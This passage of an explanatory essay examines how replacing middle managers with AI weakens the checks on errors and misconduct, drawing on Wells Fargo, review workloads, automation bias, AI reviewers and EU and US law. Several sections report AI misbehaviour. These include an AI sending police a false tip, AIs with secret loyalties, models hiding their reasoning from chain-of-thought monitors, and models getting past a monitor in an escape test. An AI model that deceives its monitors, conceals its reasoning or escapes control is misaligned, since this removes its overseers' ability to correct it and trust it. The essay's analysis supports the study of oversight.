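The two sides also disagree about what changed afterwards. According to the Financial Times, the note said that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune that these engineers don't need that approval.

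Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to deal with each day. The engineers see the effects directly, but they may also resent the cuts, and they blamed the loss of staff in general. Nothing published so far links a particular outage to the absence of a manager. We can say only that Amazon had fewer people to catch errors when its tools could make larger ones.

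### Why it can help to need many people

Nobody at Anthropic or Amazon meant any harm. Some researchers worry more about cases in which the person at the top does.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument about governments. Anyone seizing power illegally has always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and technicians, who can stop the attempt if enough of them refuse. If AI systems that obey one leader do that work instead, that check disappears. The paper also considers AI with secret loyalties, which would serve somebody other than the people who think they control it.

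*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, raises a similar worry. Governments and companies look after people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and customers. As AI takes over more of what people contribute, that dependence weakens, and institutions may gradually stop serving people even if nobody intends it.

Both works are about whole societies, but the same mechanism can also operate inside a company. Suppose an executive needs three managers to approve false safety records. If each has a 40% chance of agreeing, the top of the range that Köbis and colleagues found for human agents, the chance that all three agree is 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). With three AI agents that each comply 95% of the time, the chance is 86%.

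The executive could move the managers who refuse and try others. If 40% of managers comply, she would have to ask 7.5 people on average to fill the three posts, and the four or five who refused would know what she had asked for. Much of the protection that people provide comes from these witnesses, because any of them might call a regulator or a journalist. If an AI agent refuses, she can reword the instruction and try again.

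The calculation assumes that the managers decide independently, which they don't. Once one has signed, the next will find it easier to sign, and all three may fear the same executive. In addition, the 40% comes from an experiment about pennies. So the true gap between people and AI could be much smaller than calculated.

Replacing managers with AI could even strengthen the check against falsified records. If a model behaves as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's test, it might refuse to falsify them at every desk where the company uses it, and nobody could threaten it with dismissal. But its faults would also be repeated at every desk. An executive who found a wording that the model accepts, or who had the power to retrain it, would get her way everywhere it is used, whereas she would have to persuade three managers separately.

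It is less clear how much of this applies to delayering. Even if Dorsey had no middle managers, Block would still depend on the cooperation of about 6,000 people, so the argument is strongest against replacing most of the workforce. But front-line workers usually see only their own part. An engineer who changes a date in a database and a clerk who files the new certificate may each see nothing wrong. A manager who oversees both can see that together they have falsified a safety record, and she is senior enough for her objection to cause trouble.

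### Managers also hide things

Having many managers did not prevent misconduct at Wells Fargo. Between 2002 and 2016, employees of the American bank opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for, because their managers pressed them to meet sales targets that many could not reach honestly. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over five years, and in September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It paid another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations.

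This case is the best counterargument to everything above. The scheme needed thousands of people to cooperate, and they did. Managers at many levels passed the pressure down, but the bad news did not get far up the hierarchy. In 2017, the bank's independent directors reported after their own investigation that leaders of the retail business had played down the problem to the board. The head of that business later pleaded guilty to obstructing a government examination of the bank.

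Some managers did object. A branch manager in Pomona, California, reported that bankers in her branch were opening accounts without customers' consent, and the bank dismissed her in 2011. In 2017 the US Department of Labor ordered the bank to reinstate her. Managers are a weak check on misconduct in a company that punishes them for objecting, so it would be wrong to compare AI with a manager who always speaks up.

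If the bank had given an AI system its actual goal of selling eight products to every household, the experiments with the profit dial suggest that the system might well have opened false accounts too, and faster. But it would have been easier to catch, because an AI agent's instructions and actions are normally logged, while a manager can apply pressure in an unrecorded phone call. Köbis and colleagues also argue that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

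Such records make very large searches possible. After Anthropic found the January incident, it scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No investigator could review every conversation a company's managers had over the same months. It might still be better for someone other than Claude to read the transcripts, since a model may miss in them what it missed at the time.

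Records also show when people play down bad news. Someone removed the reference to AI from Amazon's briefing note before the meeting, but the Financial Times had seen both versions. It is not known who removed it, or whether they simply thought it was wrong.

A log can't stop a letter from going out, though, and it only helps if somebody looks at it. The company that owns the log may prefer not to. Wells Fargo's account data had contained the evidence for years. In August 2017, almost a year after the penalties, the bank published the results of a review it had paid for, which covered more than 165 million accounts and found up to 3.5 million that customers might not have authorised.

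## What can take the place of a manager's check?

Managers who oversee more people have less time to read logs and check each decision. Suppose a manager has 8 people who each make 5 important decisions a week, such as whether to refund a large customer. She spends 15 minutes reviewing each one, or 10 hours a week in total. The company then removes some of its managers and gives her 25 people, who each make 10 such decisions a week with AI's help. She still has 10 hours a week for reviews, which leaves 2.4 minutes per decision.

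| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions a week | 40 | 250 |
| Hours needed to review them all | 10 | 62.5 |
| Share she can review in 10 hours | 100% | 16% |
| Errors, if 2% of decisions are wrong | 0.8 | 5 |
| Errors she catches | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Errors that nobody sees | 0 | 4.2 |

The table assumes that a review catches every error. If it caught only half, 0.4 errors a week would have got past her before the change, and 4.6 would now. In either case she finds as many errors as she used to, so she may not notice that anything has changed.

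She could instead spend 2.4 minutes on each of the 250 decisions. That would beat reading 40 of them carefully if a quick look caught more than 16% of the errors. But her staff would then believe she had checked everything and might take less care themselves.

### What one company did when output outgrew review

In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target after ten months. By then the total number of changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them.

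The table scales the approximate results to 100 changes at the start.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

The number of changes that no person looked at rose about ninefold. AI reviewers filled much of the gap, increasing their coverage from about 19% to 84% of changes. The typical human reviewer still commented on about three changes a month and approved the extra ones silently. Reviewers with twice the load probably read less carefully, though a reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

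Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. The results could also mean that many of the old reviews had never caught much, in which case the company lost little by dropping them.

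The company's managers also went back to programming. After they adopted AI, their own output of code changes rose by about 86%, the largest increase of any group, though there were only 42 of them. Dorsey and Botha want player-coaches to work this way. The study doesn't show whether these managers spent less time on their staff as a result.

### Why people approve what they should question

People who check a machine's work tend to trust it too much, a habit known as automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors: acting on wrong advice, and missing a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In a 1999 aviation study described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present.

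The effort a correction takes, as well as trust in AI, can affect whether people correct AI mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. A manager who can approve a dismissal with one click, but has to write a page to reject it, is in a similar position.

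Reviewers can also rely on a system too little. When Kentucky gave its judges a tool that scored defendants' risk, the judges adjusted to its recommendations at first but then drifted back towards their old habits. A company can't assume its reviewers will keep using a system as intended.

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) reports that this reduces over-reliance, but that people prefer and trust the designs that don't require it. A manager who has to reach her own view on each case also does nearly as much work as she would without AI, so she couldn't do this for 250 decisions a week. Another remedy, having the AI explain its answers, takes less work. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out, but can otherwise make people rely on the AI even more.

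### Reviewing only the risky decisions

The manager can catch more errors in her 10 hours by reviewing the riskiest decisions. Suppose she can identify the 40 riskiest of the 250, and 8% of those are wrong. Reviewing them catches 3.2 of the week's five errors, four times as many as she would find in 40 decisions chosen at random. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer look at.

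The method fails when somebody misjudges the risk. The exercise in which Claude sent the police a false tip would probably not have been on anyone's list of dangerous tasks. Staff also learn which tasks get reviewed and can avoid the check. If the manager reviews every refund above $1,000, an employee in a hurry can split a $1,200 refund into two of $600.

She can guard against this by choosing some reviews at random, but she then catches fewer errors overall. If she moves 10 of her 40 reviews to decisions she considers safe, she catches 0.8 fewer errors a week among the risky ones and finds an error among the safe ones only about once every 12 weeks. The random reviews are still useful because they are her only way of discovering that her list is wrong, though that may take months.

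### Letting AI review first

An AI reviewer could read all 250 decisions and pass the suspicious ones to the manager. If it recognises 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of the sound decisions, she gets four real errors and about 25 false alarms a week. Reading them all takes her about seven hours, and she catches four errors instead of 0.8. An AI reviewer probably saves more time than any other substitute.

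It depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. At 20%, she would need about 13 hours, more than she has. Even at 10%, six out of seven warnings are false, and people learn to ignore a system that often gives false alarms. The fifth error never reaches her, and she is less likely to find it herself if she believes the AI has already checked.

A second AI reviewer might catch that error. If it also catches 80% of errors and its misses are independent of the first reviewer's, the two together miss only 0.2 errors a week, but if both overlook the same errors, they still miss one a week.

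*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, had 45 scientists assess human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people and 5.1% for a person and an AI. So a company that already has an AI reviewer would probably learn more from adding a person than from adding a second AI. The AI reviewers were still useful, because the points they raised that no human had made were correct 81.8% of the time.

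*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) surveyed people who took part in a trial of AI reviews at a large AI conference. Of the respondents, 54% found the reviews useful, but 49% thought the reviews had missed points that a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The manager in the example would need to take the AI's warnings more seriously than these respondents took the AI reviews.

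### Agents that are harder to monitor

When AI agents make the decisions, a reviewer can often read their reasoning as well as the result, because many models write out a "chain of thought" before they act. Companies commonly have one model read another's reasoning and actions so that it can block a harmful step or alert a person.

This check may be getting weaker. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute summarises the findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what their written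 reasoning shows when asked to. In one test, the institute told models to escape from a weak simulated enclosure, with a monitor that could see only their actions. Recent models got past the monitor more often than earlier ones.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing anything down, and some kinds of training give them more control over what they write. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect.

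The models in the institute's escape test were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that an agent handling refunds will hide anything. Managers have never been able to read their employees' thoughts, so they have had to judge them by their work, and they could judge agents the same way. But a company that plans to give one person hundreds of agents because another AI will read the agents' reasoning is relying on an ability that may not last.

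### Colleagues, outsiders and named owners

Employees can check one another's decisions. If each of the 25 people reviews ten decisions by a colleague, each spends 2.5 hours a week on it. The total is still 62.5 hours, so peer review spreads the work without reducing it. But colleagues often know the details better than a manager with 25 people can.

The weakness of peer review is that colleagues need favours from one another. Someone who holds up a colleague's work may soon need that colleague's approval. Colleagues also share the same targets and usually can't change them, so peer review would have been a poor defence at Wells Fargo, where so many employees were under the same pressure to sell. At the software company, the people who let the extra changes through without comment were mostly ordinary colleagues.

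A reporting line outside the hierarchy avoids some of this. An employee who thinks a director is breaking the law can go to a compliance officer, an auditor or a board committee, none of whom depend on that director for a promotion. This works only if the company protects the people who use the line and if somebody has seen enough to report. Middle managers often see enough, so a company that removes them may receive fewer reports without having fewer problems. AI agents could use such a line too. Claude Opus 5.5 always reported the faulty test in Vaid's experiment, but such a report is of little use if it goes only to the person who wants the test passed.

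The company can also name an owner for each AI agent, a person who can stop it and has to answer for what it does. Block's Buzz records which agent took each action, which helps but doesn't settle who is responsible.

A person who owns too many agents owns them in name only, because she doesn't have time to check their decisions. Someone with 30 agents that each make 20 decisions a day would have 48 seconds for each, even if she did nothing else for eight hours. Lack of time also limits how many people a manager can supervise. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she takes the blame for a failure that she had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

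### What European law requires

The law requires some of these checks, at least for decisions about workers. Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects. Most dismissals would have such effects. The exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

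An employer might try to get round the word "solely" by having somebody click a button, but this has not always worked. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled against Uber over the removal of several drivers, finding that human involvement had been little more than symbolic. A separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to pass through the EU's legislative process at the start of July 2026, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

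The EU's AI Act is more specific about the reviewer. It classes many systems that select, evaluate, promote or dismiss workers as high-risk. Employers who use one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the system's design must also help those people "remain aware" that they may rely on it too much. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for employment systems as 2 December 2027.

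People who find work through an app, such as Uber drivers, should get stronger protection from the Platform Work Directive. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend a worker's account or end the working relationship. Platforms must also employ people who can override the software, and may not punish them for doing so. Most other oversight rules ignore the risk of such punishment, but a reviewer who fears for her job is unlikely to overrule a system her employer likes.

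EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Szabová (2026) reports in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that progress had been slow by August. The key parts of the Czech draft were not due to apply until January 2027. Germany was still drafting its law in May and had no plans to extend it beyond platform work, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary had taken no steps yet. A directive generally can't be enforced against a private company until national law puts it into effect, so many drivers may have to wait.

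### What American law requires

To protect investors, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's management to assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and its chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts. At larger companies, an outside auditor also examines the controls. If one of those controls was a middle manager's approval of large invoices, a company that removes her has to find another control or, if the gap is serious enough, tell investors about it. The board's audit committee must also give employees a confidential way to raise concerns about the accounts outside the management hierarchy.

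These rules don't cover an unfair dismissal or a letter that threatens the wrong customers, unless the company's financial accounts are affected. Sarbanes-Oxley was in force for nearly all the years when Wells Fargo's staff were opening fake customer accounts.

California has passed a law about the dismissals themselves. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier version, the "No Robo Bosses Act", in October 2025 because he considered it too broad (Bloomberg Government, *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline*, 2025). On 30 September 2026 he signed its successor, SB 947, along with most of the other AI bills that unions had asked for (seven out of nine, by Johnson's count in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026).

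GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer can't use the system's output if that person finds it inaccurate or misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice that names a human contact, and the employee can ask for a description of the data the system used.

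The law's weak point is that its final text lets the reviewer use the same data that went into the system as corroboration. An earlier version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Suppose a warehouse worker's scanner is faulty and records only half of the parcels she packs. The system recommends dismissing her, and the reviewer checks the scanner data, which shows too few parcels. The reviewer might discover the fault by talking to her, but the law doesn't require this.

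The fixed penalty is also low, at $500 per violation. The company with 10,000 front-line staff and 300 dismissals a year would owe $150,000 if it broke the law once in every dismissal, which may be less than it would pay three people to review the dismissals properly. But courts can also award punitive damages and legal fees, and the employer has to show that it complied, so breaking the law could cost far more.

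Another part of California's package may help show how AI is affecting management jobs. Employers will have to disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Companies that tell investors AI has replaced their managers may be more careful about that claim when they have to make it to the state, though it won't always be clear what counts as causing a layoff.

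### Can a required check be empty?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 such policies and concludes that people can't provide the oversight most of them require. Reviewers end up approving decisions without properly checking them. The policy then makes a bad system look acceptable, and officials can blame the reviewer when the system fails.

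The evidence on automation bias and the rise of silent approvals at the software company both support him. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that a person can remain formally responsible while the system shapes what she notices and how confident she feels. The California reviewer who looks only at the scanner data would be a good example.

But Green's evidence is mostly about people who have to approve or reject a recommendation. A review that starts with a complaint is different because the person complaining can give the reviewer information the system lacked. The warehouse worker, for example, knows that her scanner was broken and has every reason to say so. Reviewing only contested decisions also takes much less time than reviewing all of them.

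*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats oversight as a problem of organisation first and interface design second. On that view, if a reviewer rubber-stamps decisions, the company has given them too many cases or too little authority, and it can change both. A manager who has 40 decisions a week and the power to reverse them is much better placed to check them than one who has 250. This is a fair reply, but giving each reviewer fewer cases removes much of the saving that led the company to cut managers.

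Green proposes keeping human oversight but requiring institutions to show that their checks work before relying on them. Companies could do this too. Airport security software inserts false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. An employer could similarly plant ten wrong recommendations among the hundreds a manager reviews, and reverse any she approves. If she misses eight, she needs fewer cases, more time or better tools.
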